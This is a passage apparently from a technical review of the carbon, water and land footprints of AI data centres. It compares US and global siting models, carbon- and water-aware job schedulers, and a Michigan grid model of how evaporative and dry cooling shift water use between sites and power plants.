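3. Estimate PUE and WUE for each state from its climate. Both are higher in hot states such as Florida than in cool ones such as Washington. Nobody outside the companies knows which cooling systems they use, so the model takes the average of the best and worst practice.
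4. Project each grid's carbon and water intensity. This comes from ReEDS, a model of how the US power system will expand, which NREL developed. The run includes the expected data centre load and policies such as the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidised clean energy.
5. Allocate the servers. In the base case, each state's share follows the floor area of the large data centres that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Tesla run or are building there.
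6. Add up electricity, water and carbon for the whole country.

If training takes up 30% of computing capacity, as Xiao and colleagues assume, the second step gives an average utilisation of 39% and an average power draw of about 48% of rated power.

Under the middle of five growth scenarios, US AI servers use an average of 174 TWh of electricity, consume 860 billion litres of water and cause 27 million tonnes of emissions a year. Across all five scenarios, the ranges are 147 to 245 TWh, 731 to 1,125 billion litres and 24 to 44 million tonnes. Power plants and reservoirs account for 71% of the water and on-site cooling for 29%.

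The forecast of server numbers is the least certain part, but it has little effect on how locations rank, which depends on the fourth step. Varying the main assumptions about servers changes total electricity use by up to about 40%, and water use and carbon emissions change almost in proportion.

The fourth step's carbon estimate is optimistic. Dividing the mid-case emissions by the electricity gives 154 grams per kilowatt-hour, less than half of the roughly 345 that Aczel and colleagues' figures imply for the US grid today. Some of that gap may reflect where the companies have built, but much of it must come from the projected growth of wind and solar, whose Inflation Reduction Act tax credits Congress shortened in 2025. In Xiao and colleagues' pessimistic case, where renewable energy stays expensive, emissions are only 20% higher than in the mid-case, still far below today's average per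 kilowatt-hour. Their water estimate varies less, by no more than 2.5% in either direction, whether renewables are cheap or expensive.

### Carbon-led and water-led siting

Xiao and colleagues ranked the country's grid balancing areas by projected carbon emissions per unit of server electricity, by projected water footprint, and by the two combined. A balancing area is a zone within which an operator matches electricity supply to demand. For each ranking, they placed the servers in the best 25%, 50% or 75% of areas and left everything else in the model unchanged.

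Siting servers by carbon cut emissions but raised the water footprint. Many of the areas with the lowest carbon intensity are in California, Oregon, Washington and New England, where hydropower supplies part of the electricity, and the model includes reservoir evaporation in hydropower's water footprint. Siting them by water or by the combined ranking substantially cut both the carbon and water footprints.

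The extremes show how much is at stake. In the best and worst cases, which use the top and bottom quarter of locations, the effects on the base case are:

| | Best quarter | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | −49% | +90% |
| Water footprint | −52% | +354% |

The worst quarter emits nearly four times as much carbon as the best and consumes more than nine times as much water. Bad siting raises water consumption by a far larger factor because a few grids have water intensities many times the average, while no grid can have a much higher carbon intensity than one that burns only coal.

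An operator may not be able to achieve both of the cuts in the middle column. The main article defines the cases only as the top and bottom 25% of locations. If the carbon figure comes from ranking locations by carbon and the water figure from ranking them by water, the two figures describe different sets of locations, and the best layout for carbon would not achieve the water saving. The same doubt applies to the headline result that best practice in siting, cooling and grid development together could cut carbon by 73% and water by 86%.

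### Why the two rules give different results

The power sources each rule favours explain the asymmetry. Low-carbon sources include both hydropower, which uses the most water, and wind, which uses the least, so a rule based only on carbon does not distinguish between them. A rule based only on water disfavours hydropower and favours wind and solar panels, which are also low in carbon. But it also favours gas, which uses less water than coal or nuclear power.

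Four invented grids show the effect. The carbon and water figures use the factors in Attenni's table, and the two land columns use Lovering and colleagues' medians. The first land column counts only the ground that equipment covers, and the second counts the whole wind farm and gas field.

| Grid | Carbon (g/kWh) | Water (L/kWh) | Land, ground covered (ha/TWh) | Land, whole area (ha/TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
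| Existing hub: 40% gas, 30% coal, 30% nuclear | 446 | 1.6 | 466 | 1,062 |
| Hydropower region: 70% hydropower, 20% gas, 10% nuclear | 116 | 12.3 | 538 | 836 |
| Wind region: 60% wind, 40% gas | 203 | 0.4 | 242 | 7,960 |
| Gas region: 90% gas, 10% wind | 442 | 1.0 | 382 | 2,910 |

Under the carbon rule, an operator moves from the existing hub to the hydropower region, which cuts emissions by 74% but raises water consumption nearly eightfold. Under the water rule, the operator moves to the wind region, which cuts emissions by 54% and water consumption by 72%.

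If the wind region did not exist, an operator following the water rule would choose the gas region. Water consumption would fall by 37% and emissions would barely change. If the operator started in the hydropower region, following the water rule would raise emissions whichever other grid it moved to. Water-led siting lowers carbon in the United States because the country has windy and sunny areas with little hydropower, and because many of its existing data centres run on fossil-heavy grids. Neither condition holds everywhere, and in Sweden or Norway a water-led rule might well move servers abroad to gas-powered grids.

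If the model counted net instead of gross evaporation from reservoirs, the penalty on carbon-led siting would shrink, more in New England than in California.

### The case for Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota

To choose states, Xiao and colleagues combined their rankings with maps of current water scarcity and untapped renewable energy. Texas has the most balancing areas in the top quarter, top half and top three-quarters for water and carbon. They list Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota as "optimal candidates" for AI servers, citing the states' abundant wind and sun, low water scarcity and favourable projected carbon and water intensities.

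Xiao and colleagues recommend Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota for their high renewable potential and low water scarcity. Texas, Nebraska and South Dakota fit that description, since they are among the ten states with the most renewable potential and not among the ten with the worst water scarcity. Montana does not fit, because it is on the scarcity list and missing from the renewables list. It was probably included because of its carbon and water rankings. Kansas and Oklahoma also have plenty of renewable potential and are not on the scarcity list, but Xiao and colleagues do not recommend them.

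State averages also hide differences in water supply within a state as large as Texas. The most promising region in the study is arid West Texas, according to Grist, an environmental news outlet, partly because few people live there and it has groundwater that data centres could use for cooling. Guidi and Dominici (2026) mapped 472 very large US facilities in *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. They found that the burden of on-site cooling water is concentrated in stressed basins in the West and the south-central states, while the burden of water for electricity falls mostly on a few eastern grid regions that rely on fossil fuels. Moving from Virginia to West Texas could therefore lower the national total but increase cooling demand in a water-stressed basin.

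Xiao and colleagues acknowledge practical obstacles. Texas might have to supply another 74 to 178 TWh a year for AI servers, while its renewable plants currently generate 139 TWh in total. The upper figure is more than all US AI servers use in an average year of the mid-case. Meeting the extra demand in Texas with clean power would require a great deal of new generation and transmission in a state whose lines are already congested. Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota host few data centres, so they would need better broadband and security, which would add to the cost and emissions of moving there.

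The industry has not gone far in this direction. Wired's *If the US Has to Build Data Centers* counted more than 650 data centres in Virginia, 39 in Nebraska and five in South Dakota. It also reported that Nebraska's utilities had invested heavily in gas in 2025 and left most of the state's wind potential unused. If servers are installed there before wind farms are built, they will not achieve the carbon saving that put Nebraska on the list. Fengqi You, a co-author of the study, told Inside Climate News that policymakers should steer new projects away from Northern Virginia, although the model projects that the area will remain the largest hub through 2030.

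### How much location matters

In Xiao and colleagues' best case, moving the servers cuts emissions and water use more than any other measure. Of 187.5 million tonnes of emissions over the seven years, moving the servers avoids 91.7 million, a cleaner grid avoids 24.8 million, and better cooling and server use avoid 21.2 million. Of 6.0 trillion litres of water, moving the servers saves 3.1 trillion, and better cooling and server use save 1.9 trillion.

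emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It attributes roughly 97% of the projected growth in data centres' carbon emissions and local air pollution damage from 2024 to 2030 to the sheer increase in scale. Changes in siting account for the other 3%, and emLab infers that policies nudging data centres towards other locations would do little.

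The 3% measures how much developers' planned sites differ from their existing ones, and the difference is evidently small. Xiao and colleagues estimate what would happen if nearly all developers chose other sites. Both results could be right, in which case a gentle incentive would achieve almost nothing and only a large relocation would produce savings on the scale of Xiao's best case. That best case is also an upper limit that depends on filling the top quarter of grid areas without altering them.

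### Land is missing from the ranking

Xiao and colleagues do not model land. This matters more in their study than in most, because they recommend three of their four states largely for wind and solar power that has not been built yet.

The choice of site could depend on how land is measured. The hypothetical wind region above takes about half as much land as the existing hub if only the ground covered is counted, but more than seven times as much if the whole area is counted. A rule that minimised carbon, water and whole-area land use together might not choose it.

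By the same arithmetic, if wind supplied all of Texas's extra 74 to 178 TWh, pads and roads would cover roughly 100 to 230 square kilometres. The wind farms would extend over 8,900 to 21,400 square kilometres, or up to about 3% of the state. Cattle and crops could share most of that area, so this burden is not a reason to reject Texas, but the ranking omits it. Solar panels would occupy something like 1,200 to 2,900 square kilometres at the land factor in Attenni's table, and would leave much less room for other uses.

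Land also limits where data centres can go. Janosov (2026), in *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data*, divided the contiguous United States into hexagons and looked for ones that resemble the places where very large data centres already stand. He compared transmission lines, substations, summer heat, floodplains, slopes, built-up land and other features, and excluded protected land. Each hexagon's score was the lower of its environmental and power scores, so good land could not make up for a weak grid connection. He estimated that there is room for roughly 24 to 78 gigawatts (GW) in total, including existing capacity.

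Because Janosov's method learns from past siting choices, it scores places like Virginia higher and places like South Dakota lower, whatever their merits. It is a better guide to where developers will find it easy to build than to where building is physically possible. Still, it shows that a layout can look excellent on carbon and water but include many areas where developers would struggle to build.

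More complete tools are being developed. *Energy-Water-Land Frameworks for Data Center Siting and Operations* (Macknick, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for weighing energy, water and land together in siting decisions. The laboratory behind ReEDS, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, published the framework.

### A global model that minimises cost

Most developers choose sites for money and speed, so a model that minimises cost is closer to how they behave. Qu, Shi and colleagues built one for the whole world in 2030 in *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026). They reason that data centres in crowded hubs wait years for a grid connection, whereas data can travel through fibre-optic cables almost at once. They ask what would happen if companies built new data centres where power is available and sent computing work there.

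The model estimates construction costs in more than 4,000 provinces and states, then allocates new capacity to minimise construction and operating costs plus a penalty for every unit of capacity that stays unconnected. Qu and colleagues ran it under 36 scenarios, which combine four forecasts of data centre growth with nine climate policy paths, and compared the results with a case in which companies expand power supplies around existing hubs.

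The model keeps 5% of computing local for work that has to stay close to its users, such as controlling robots. Most of the rest must complete a round trip within 100 milliseconds. The model assumes 5 milliseconds for processing and 0.012 milliseconds of round-trip delay per kilometre, which allows for cables that do not run straight, so a site can be up to about 7,900 kilometres from its users. That is much farther than Virginia to Quebec or Frankfurt to Riyadh. A 50-millisecond limit reduces the distance to 3,750 kilometres but increases the share of capacity still waiting for a connection by only about 3%.

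In the model, water and land affect construction costs, for instance because dry regions may need more expensive cooling and land prices vary. They also limit what can be built. In each region, on-site cooling and any on-site power plants must stay within a water budget based mainly on national data on industrial water withdrawals. On-site power plants must also fit on suitable land, which excludes forests, wetlands, protected areas, steep slopes and, under conservative assumptions, cropland.

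Because the model limits water use instead of scoring it, once a region is under its water budget the model does not favour a site that uses half as much water unless this saves money. The budget also omits the water that distant power plants consume to supply the grid, which made up most of the water footprint in Xiao's study, and the land limit omits the land those plants occupy. The published results include no global totals for water or land, so readers cannot tell whether the carbon saving increased the use of either.

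Carbon is not part of the objective at all, but emissions fall anyway. Moving the computing cuts the annual emissions of new data centres from 184.9 to 114.8 million tonnes, a drop of 38%, after adding 13.1 million tonnes for sending the data. Construction costs fall by 44–47% compared with building private power plants at the hubs. The carbon effect varies greatly by route:

| New capacity moves from | To | Change in CO2 (million tonnes a year) |
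|---|---|---|
| United States | Canada | −54.4 |
| Central and Western Europe | Nordic countries | −20.9 |
| Europe | Middle East | +1.4 |
| Europe | North Africa | +16.8 |

The saving comes mainly from the first route, because Canada's grid emits over 60% less carbon per kilowatt-hour than the US grid. The figure deserves caution, though, because the model simplifies Canada's grid. Qu and colleagues reconstruct the transmission networks of 24 major data centre countries but represent every other country's power system, including Canada's, as a single point. This merges hydropower-rich Quebec with gas-burning Alberta and assumes there is no bottleneck between them. The simplification matters because Canada receives 46.7% of all relocated capacity in the slow-growth forecast. Hydropower is also one of Canada's attractions, but the model omits evaporation from its reservoirs.

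The usual burden shift comes from siting by carbon, which can increase water use, as in Xiao's study. On the routes to North Africa and the Middle East, the model instead sites servers by cost, which increases carbon emissions. Qu and colleagues explain that such routes appear when land availability, water limits or digital connections dominate the decision. The Arabian Peninsula has cheap energy and good cable links, but its grid is much more carbon-intensive than the European grids it would relieve. Emissions in the Middle East and North Africa rise by 29.4 million tonnes a year.

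These routes give Europe cheaper and faster construction, but the results do not justify concluding that they trade carbon for water. North Africa and Arabia are among the driest places on Earth, and in the model, water scarcity makes construction there more expensive. The water limits only restrict how much these regions can accept.

Low-carbon sites fill first, so the average saving from siting will probably shrink as the industry expands, unless those regions add clean power as fast as the servers arrive. In the slow-growth forecast, Nordic countries take more than 60% of the capacity that the model relocates in its European portion. In the fastest-growth forecast, they run short of suitable sites, and the Middle East takes more than 40%. Canada's share of all relocated capacity falls from 46.7% to 29.3% between the two forecasts.

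### What siting models cannot show

All of these models work with regions much larger than a river basin. Xiao and colleagues map water scarcity by state, and Qu and colleagues use national withdrawal figures. Neither study can show whether a particular aquifer or stream could support a new data centre, or which basin would lose water to the power plants supplying it. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026), an analysis of more than 4,000 US data centres, found that water stress at power plants can outweigh stress at the data centre site in many major markets.

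The models also assume that good sites are available. Xiao's rankings leave out permits, local opposition and competing plans for the land. Qu's model excludes some kinds of land in advance, but a farmer may refuse to sell one of the remaining parcels, or a nearby town may object. Qu's model also leaves out data security and energy security, which could stop a European government from letting its hospitals' computing move to Algeria or Saudi Arabia.

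Evidence on past siting suggests that developers weigh siting factors differently from the models. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine*, an account of the university's research, reports that data centres follow existing infrastructure and that local water shortages seem to influence their location less. *The Data Center Treasure Hunt*, a post on a Springer Nature research blog, lists concentrations of IT workers, good broadband and retired coal plants among the factors that attract data centres. A retired coal plant leaves behind a strong grid connection, which may matter more to a developer than a low-carbon grid.

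Siting models usually hold each grid's carbon and water intensity fixed as they move servers between locations. ReEDS accounts for projected data centre demand, but Xiao and colleagues apply the same base scenario to every layout, so the Texas grid's carbon and water intensity apparently stays the same however many servers are placed there.

*Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) uses a model of 16 US regions that lets the power system respond. It places new loads where the existing grid has the most room, provided that the loads can cut demand at critical hours. Under this rule, 90% of the first 10 GW goes to California, Texas and a southern part of the Mountain West, mainly because batteries there can cover the new peak. California is one of the most water-scarce states on Xiao's list. The South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia,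 gets less than 4 GW of the 49 GW that data centres are expected to add by 2030, although announced projects would put about 13 GW there.

In every modelled case, the generation that served the new load emitted more CO2 per kilowatt-hour than the existing grid. Allowing new power plants to be built narrowed the gap, with emissions per kilowatt-hour up to 24% lower than when existing plants had to supply all the power. A siting model that multiplies the new load by the grid's average carbon intensity will therefore tend to understate emissions at every site, and by different amounts, which could change how the sites rank.

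## Simulations that move computing jobs between existing data centres

A company with data centres in several regions chooses a site for each computing job. Its scheduler, the software that decides where and when jobs run, can send a job to the region with the cleanest electricity at that moment or hold it until the electricity gets cleaner. Researchers test such scheduling rules by replaying records of real jobs against past grid data and adding up the impacts under each rule.

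These simulations are relevant to siting because they also test the choice of location, but with the buildings fixed. They don't require forecasts of how many servers companies will buy or which power plants investors will build, so any difference between two runs comes from the rule for assigning jobs. Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefits of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting*, criticised earlier work for measuring the gains only for specific workloads in select regions. Limited coverage is still a weakness, as the simulations that add water and land cover only four or five regions each.

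### How a scheduler scores a region

Attenni and colleagues start from the three formulas for a kilowatt-hour of computing. Grams, litres and hectares do not add up, so they first put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised value = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest and highest values come from all the candidate regions and hours. The scheduler multiplies each normalised value by a weight, adds the three results and multiplies the sum by the electricity the job needs. If the job's data has to move, the scheduler adds a term for the electricity the network uses. It then picks the region, or the region and start time, with the lowest total. Putting all the weight on carbon gives a carbon-only rule.

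The four invented grids from the siting section illustrate this. The land figures here include the full area of wind farms and gas fields, the buildings are identical, and each indicator has a weight of one third.

| Region | Carbon (0–1) | Water (0–1) | Land (0–1) | Score | Score if an all-coal region joins the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hub | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Hydropower region | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
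| Wind region | 0.26 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gas region | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

With four candidate regions, the scheduler sends the job to the hydropower region. Adding a fifth region that burns only coal moves the job to the existing hub, although the scheduler never sends a job to the coal region. The coal region widens the range of the carbon scale from 330 to 704 grams per kilowatt-hour, which shrinks the differences in carbon score among the other four regions by more than half and leaves the hub with the lowest overall score. The job then runs on a grid that emits 446 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 116.

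Equal weights therefore do not give water a fixed value in carbon. One litre counts as much as 28 grams of CO2 equivalent in the first case and 59 grams in the second. The results also depend on how land is defined. If land means only the ground that equipment covers, the wind region ranks first by a wide margin in the four-region case.

### Four Azure regions and five AWS regions

Attenni and colleagues ran two simulations. The first simulated cloud functions, which are short pieces of code that run on request, in Microsoft's Azure regions in Sweden, Texas, Iowa and Virginia. The researchers generated 100,000 requests a day for a week from a 2019 Azure record. They assumed that users would tolerate the delay of running a function in another region but not a later start.

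The second simulation used Amazon Web Services (AWS) regions in Virginia, California, Frankfurt, London and Stockholm. It included 50,000 data-processing jobs over a week. Their sizes and running times came from real traces, but their start regions and arrival times were randomly generated. Here the scheduler could also delay jobs. In both simulations the baseline ran every job in the region where it originated, and Attenni and colleagues repeated the test for one week in each season.

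The January results for moving jobs between regions, without delaying them, are:

| Rule | Azure carbon | Azure water | Azure land | AWS carbon | AWS water | AWS land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon only | −91% | +129% | +15% | −52% | +88% | −20% |
| Water only | +43% | −56% | −6% | +4% | −34% | +19% |
| Land only | +23% | −46% | −45% | +28% | −11% | −37% |
| Equal weights | +23% | −47% | −46% | +1% | −3% | −17% |

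The carbon-only rule raised water consumption sharply in both simulations and in every season, because it favoured Sweden. In the AWS simulation, about half the jobs went to Stockholm. Xiao and colleagues also found that water consumption rose when they chose US server locations by carbon emissions, and the increase again depends on how analysts count evaporation from reservoirs.

The effect on land use is much less stable. In the Azure case, the carbon-only rule raised land use by 8–15% in three of the four weeks but cut it by 18% in April. In the AWS case, it cut land use all year. Sweden needs more land per kilowatt-hour than most US grids but less than Germany or the United Kingdom, so whether moving jobs there raises or lowers land use depends on where they come from.

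Equal weights gave almost the same result as the land-only rule in the Azure case. Attenni and colleagues explain that the equal-weight score followed the normalised land figures much more closely than the carbon or water ones. They describe the mix as a balanced reduction of all three footprints, but in their own Azure results carbon emissions were 18–26% higher in all four weeks.

The description fits the AWS case better. When the scheduler could also delay jobs by up to four hours, equal weights lowered carbon by 3–13%, water by 4–19% and land by 17–24% across the seasons. So a scheduler can avoid burden shifting relative to leaving jobs where they start, but it gives up most of the carbon saving. When Attenni and colleagues split the weight between carbon and water and ignored land, the AWS result resembled the water-only result, except that carbon did not rise.

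Delaying jobs without moving them saved much less, 6–12% even when jobs could wait up to 48 hours, but it shifted little burden between carbon, water and land. When jobs could wait up to four hours, the carbon-only rule cut both carbon and water by about 2–5% and changed land use by less than 2% in either direction.

### Why the water rule raised carbon

Choosing sites based on water lowered carbon emissions in Xiao and colleagues' US model, but the water-only scheduler raised them by 43% in the Azure case. The results are compatible because the two rules had different starting points and different regions to choose from.

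If the Azure requests originated evenly across the four regions and baseline emissions are set at 100, the three US regions must average about 130, because the carbon-only rule sent everything to Sweden and cut emissions to about 9. Moving only the Swedish quarter of the jobs to an average US region would therefore raise emissions by 30%. The water-only rule has to do something like this, because Swedish hydropower has by far the highest water factor of any large power source in the four grids. The other 13 percentage points of the water-only rule's increase come from favouring US regions with above-average carbon intensity.

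In the US model, servers could move from fossil-heavy grids to windy areas with little hydropower. The Azure list had one very clean grid, but the water rule excluded it, and the list had no equivalent replacement.

The AWS simulation supports this explanation. Its water-only rule sent about 40% of jobs to London, whose grid had the lowest water intensity and was not especially high in carbon. In three of the four weeks, emissions rose by 4% or less, but land use rose by about 20%, probably because the United Kingdom's biomass power has a high land factor. In July, emissions rose by 27%.

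### Adding water scarcity to the score

Attenni and colleagues count a litre of water used in Sweden the same as a litre used in California, and suggest adding water stress in future work. Iglesias Blanco, Heredia and colleagues (2026) included water stress in *GreenDirector*, which covers two networks of European research centres. AI4EOSC serves scientists who train AI models, and DIRAC distributes large numbers of independent scientific jobs.

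For each electricity zone, the score combines carbon intensity with the water consumed in generating the electricity, which is multiplied by a monthly factor for water scarcity where the plants stand. Both quantities are updated every 15 minutes and adjusted for imported power. Each is divided by its highest value in Europe at that moment, and the score weights carbon at 0.71 and water at 0.29. The weights come from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which gives climate change about 21% and water use 8.5% of the total across its 16 impact categories. The scheduler ranks sites by how much work their processors do per unit of this combined burden, after allowing for PUE.

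Weighting water use by local scarcity nearly reverses the ranking of zones. Nordic zones have the highest unweighted water use, up to 29 litres per kilowatt-hour, but almost the lowest after weighting, because water there is plentiful. Spain and Turkey rise in the ranking. A Slovak centre gets a better score than a Spanish one, 80 out of 100 against 75, because the Spanish centre is in a drier region. It does so even though its electricity has carbon emissions of 175 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 94 for the Spanish centre.

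Such reversals are rare, because water has much less influence on the combined burden than its 29% weight suggests. In three-quarters of the monthly readings, scarcity-weighted water is below a tenth of the European maximum, so it does little to distinguish zones. Carbon accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in the combined burden. As with Attenni's land figures, an indicator's influence depends on the spread of its values as well as its weight.

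Iglesias Blanco and colleagues replayed 133,631 DIRAC jobs at four sites in France, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. Although their scheduler's rule included water scarcity, it raised scarcity-weighted water use by 56% while cutting carbon emissions by 43%, compared with considering the sites in random order.

The scheduler probably emitted very little more carbon than a carbon-only rule would have, though the study did not run one for comparison. French electricity emits about 19 grams per kilowatt-hour and the other three grids 181 to 308, so a carbon-only scheduler would also have filled the French site first. The Dutch site came second, with 31% of the jobs, even though its grid is the dirtiest of the four. The published scores imply that its servers do nearly three times as much work per kilowatt-hour as the British ones, enough to make up for the dirtier power.

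The 56% rise also starts from a low base. French electricity has about a thirtieth of the scarcity-weighted water use of Spanish electricity, and the other three grids are similarly low. The replay included no site in a dry region, although the score was designed for such cases. AI4EOSC has centres in Spain and Turkey, but the test there artificially favoured the Turkish centre, which actually scores poorly, to check whether it would fill first. It did, so the software follows the score, but the test could not show any environmental gain.

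Iglesias Blanco and colleagues also ran the scheduler on live jobs for a European neutrino experiment, for five days with the new ranking and five with random ordering. With the new ranking, computing work per kilogram of CO2 equivalent was 50% higher, but scarcity-weighted water use per unit of work was also about 10% higher. This is weaker evidence than the replay because the two periods had different jobs and grid conditions, but it is one of the few results from a working system.

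### Whether the jobs could move

Attenni and colleagues assume that every region always has free servers, citing the surplus capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount. The assumption may hold for a few flexible jobs, but the carbon-only rule in the Azure case sends all four regions' requests to Sweden, and no operator keeps that much capacity idle.

GreenDirector's replay is more realistic because each site had limited capacity. The French site took 63% of the jobs and then filled up. The carbon advantage was greatest in the first four hours and shrank as jobs spilled over to dirtier grids, which is probably one reason the saving was 43% rather than closer to the 91% in the Azure case. Iglesias Blanco and colleagues add that if many operators followed the same signal, they would crowd into the same zones and reduce the differences that make shifting worthwhile. The siting models run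 into the same problem when Canada and the Nordic countries fill up.

The Azure simulation understates the difficulty of moving jobs that need data, because its functions carry none. For the AWS jobs, Attenni and colleagues assume that the network uses 0.06 kWh per gigabyte. Under the carbon-only rule, transfers made up 13% of the remaining carbon footprint if the scheduler sent the data again for every move, and 7% if each region kept a copy. Transfers never exceeded 6% of the water footprint or 8% of the land footprint. A simpler carbon-only scheduler that used only the current carbon intensity and ignored transfers did worse than not moving the jobs.

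Transfers also cost money, about $1,450 for the week under the carbon-only rule with repeated sending. That version avoided roughly 8 of the 17.5 or so tonnes the jobs would have emitted without being moved, so the fees work out at about $180 per tonne avoided. Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues also warn that carbon-aware shifting brings performance penalties and extra costs. Privacy law can rule out a move altogether, and delaying the job may then be the only option.

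Distance also limits where jobs can move. Central Sweden is about 8,400 kilometres from Texas, farther than Qu and colleagues' siting model allows for work with a 100-millisecond limit. Neither of Attenni's workloads is AI. A request to a language model is short, like a cloud function, but it can run only where suitable chips have already loaded the model. Operators can choose the location of a large training run once, at the start, which makes the choice more like siting than scheduling.

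### What a moved job changes

Both studies count only operational impacts, and GreenDirector also leaves out on-site cooling water. Omitting server manufacture is reasonable for a single job, since the servers exist wherever it runs. It is less reasonable for a policy of following clean power, because the operator has to keep spare machines in clean regions while others stand idle, so more servers must be made. Samanta (2025) found that the water used in making and disposing of hardware can be large enough to change a water-aware scheduler's decisions.

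Other local effects are missing too. Hoffmann (2026) warned that shifting jobs by carbon alone can increase people's exposure to air pollution and further strain constrained grids. The paper's scheduling framework, Orca, adds signals for air pollution and scarcity-weighted water to the carbon signal.

Iglesias Blanco and colleagues left out land use because the area a power plant occupies does not change with its output. Moving a job to Sweden for an afternoon does not lead anyone to build a wind farm. Their study does count hydropower's water use, although a single job does not change a reservoir's evaporation either. Companies would build new plants only in response to lasting demand, so Attenni's water and land figures are more useful as a small model of where to site data centres than as a measure of what a scheduler changes in a week.

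Errors in the rough estimates of on-site land could hardly change a ranking, because electricity generation needs much more land. Attenni and colleagues assume that each site's computing equipment draws 100 megawatts all year, or 0.876 terawatt-hours. On that basis, the Swedish Azure site takes about 148 hectares per terawatt-hour and the Iowa site about 4. They state that AWS data centres cover 450,000 square metres in total, but the areas in their table imply ten times as much. Even the larger figure gives only 13 to 27 hectares per terawatt-hour. Electricity generation needs around 900 to 1,800 hectares per terawatt-hour on the two invented grids in the accounting section.

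## Grid and river-basin models of added demand

Siting models and job schedulers mostly use average factors, but the plants that respond to a new load can differ greatly from the grid's average. Operators run the cheapest available plants first, so wind, solar and nuclear plants are usually generating all they can before a new data centre connects. Plants with spare capacity, often gas or coal, serve the extra load and consume water in the river basins where they stand.

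An average can be misleading because the type of plant that serves added demand can change from hour to hour. An invented grid has 3,500 megawatts (MW) of nuclear power, 14,500 MW of gas, some wind and some coal, and its operator uses gas before coal because gas is cheaper. On a mild night, customers use 10,000 MW. Nuclear supplies 3,500 of that, wind 1,500 and gas 5,000, so the gas plants have ample room to serve a new data centre. On a hot afternoon, customers use 19,000 MW and wind supplies only 1,000. Every gas plant is already at full output, so a coal plant has to serve the data centre.

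| | Mild night | Hot afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Average water intensity (L/kWh) | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| Water intensity of the plant that responds | 0.73 (gas) | 1.98 (coal) |
| Average carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 251 | 377 |
| Carbon intensity of the plant that responds | 490 (gas) | 820 (coal) |

From night to afternoon, the average water intensity falls by 18%, while the responding plant's nearly triples. Using averages would overstate the data centre's indirect water use by about 70% at night and understate it by nearly half in the afternoon. It would also understate the data centre's carbon by roughly half at both times.

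Averages can also assign water use to the wrong river. *Balancing Bits and Drops* partly corrects this by tracing a data centre's electricity to the plants that generate it and weighting the water stress at each plant by that plant's output. But it uses the average water intensity of the electricity supplied, so it describes the plants that were already running, not the ones that raise their output to meet added demand.

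### From server load to power plant

*Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) presents a model of Michigan that traces the added load to individual power plants. The model calculates the site's grid electricity and direct water use from the servers' load, using PUE and WUE values from simulations in a 2024 US Department of Energy report.

The grid part of the model contains 266 Michigan power plants with a combined capacity of 32.4 gigawatts. For every hour of a year, software finds the cheapest combination of plants that meets demand in four regions of the state. Wind and solar cost nothing to run in the model, hydropower costs $15 per megawatt-hour, nuclear and gas $23, coal $41, biomass $45 and oil $90. Alston and colleagues run the year once without the data centre and once with it, and the difference in a plant's output is its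 response to the new load.

They then multiply each plant's response by the water it consumes per kilowatt-hour that month. Most of these water figures come from the US Energy Information Administration, and if a plant has not reported, the model uses the median for its technology. The averages are 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour for nuclear, 2.0 for coal and 0.7 for gas. The invented example uses these averages.

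This model gives hydropower a water intensity of zero because it counts only what the new load changes. Michigan's dams already run near full output without the data centre, so an analyst should not credit the new load with their low carbon emissions either.

### What evaporative and dry cooling trade

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. In a common design, a chiller (a large refrigeration machine) moves heat from the building to an outdoor loop. If that loop ends in a cooling tower, the tower sprays warm water into a stream of air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest enough to be reused. Evaporating a litre removes roughly 0.65 kWh of heat.

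If the loop ends in a dry cooler, fans blow air over sealed pipes and nothing evaporates, but the fluid inside cannot get cooler than the outdoor air. The chiller must then release heat at a higher temperature, so its compressor uses more electricity, especially on hot afternoons. Evaporative cooling therefore uses less electricity but more water on site than dry cooling.

The terms "liquid-cooled" and "closed-loop" do not show which kind of cooling a building uses, because they often describe only how heat leaves the servers. A closed indoor loop can transfer its heat to an open cooling tower outside. The closed loops themselves need little water. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data centre takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

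Alston and colleagues tested three cooling systems at a hypothetical data centre in Oakland County, near Detroit, whose servers draw a constant 200 MW. The results for one year are:

| Cooling system | Electricity (TWh) | Direct water (million m³) | Indirect water (million m³) | Total water (million m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller (evaporative) | 3.08 | 6.45 | 4.48 | 10.93 |
| Hybrid | 2.76 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 7.19 |
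| Air-cooled chiller (dry) | 4.06 | 0.21 | 5.91 | 6.12 |

Switching from evaporative to dry cooling cuts direct water use by 97% and total water use by 44%, but raises both electricity use and indirect water use at power plants by 32%. Power plants account for 41% of the water footprint with evaporative cooling and nearly all of it with dry cooling, so an operator that reported only on-site water would appear to have almost eliminated its water use.

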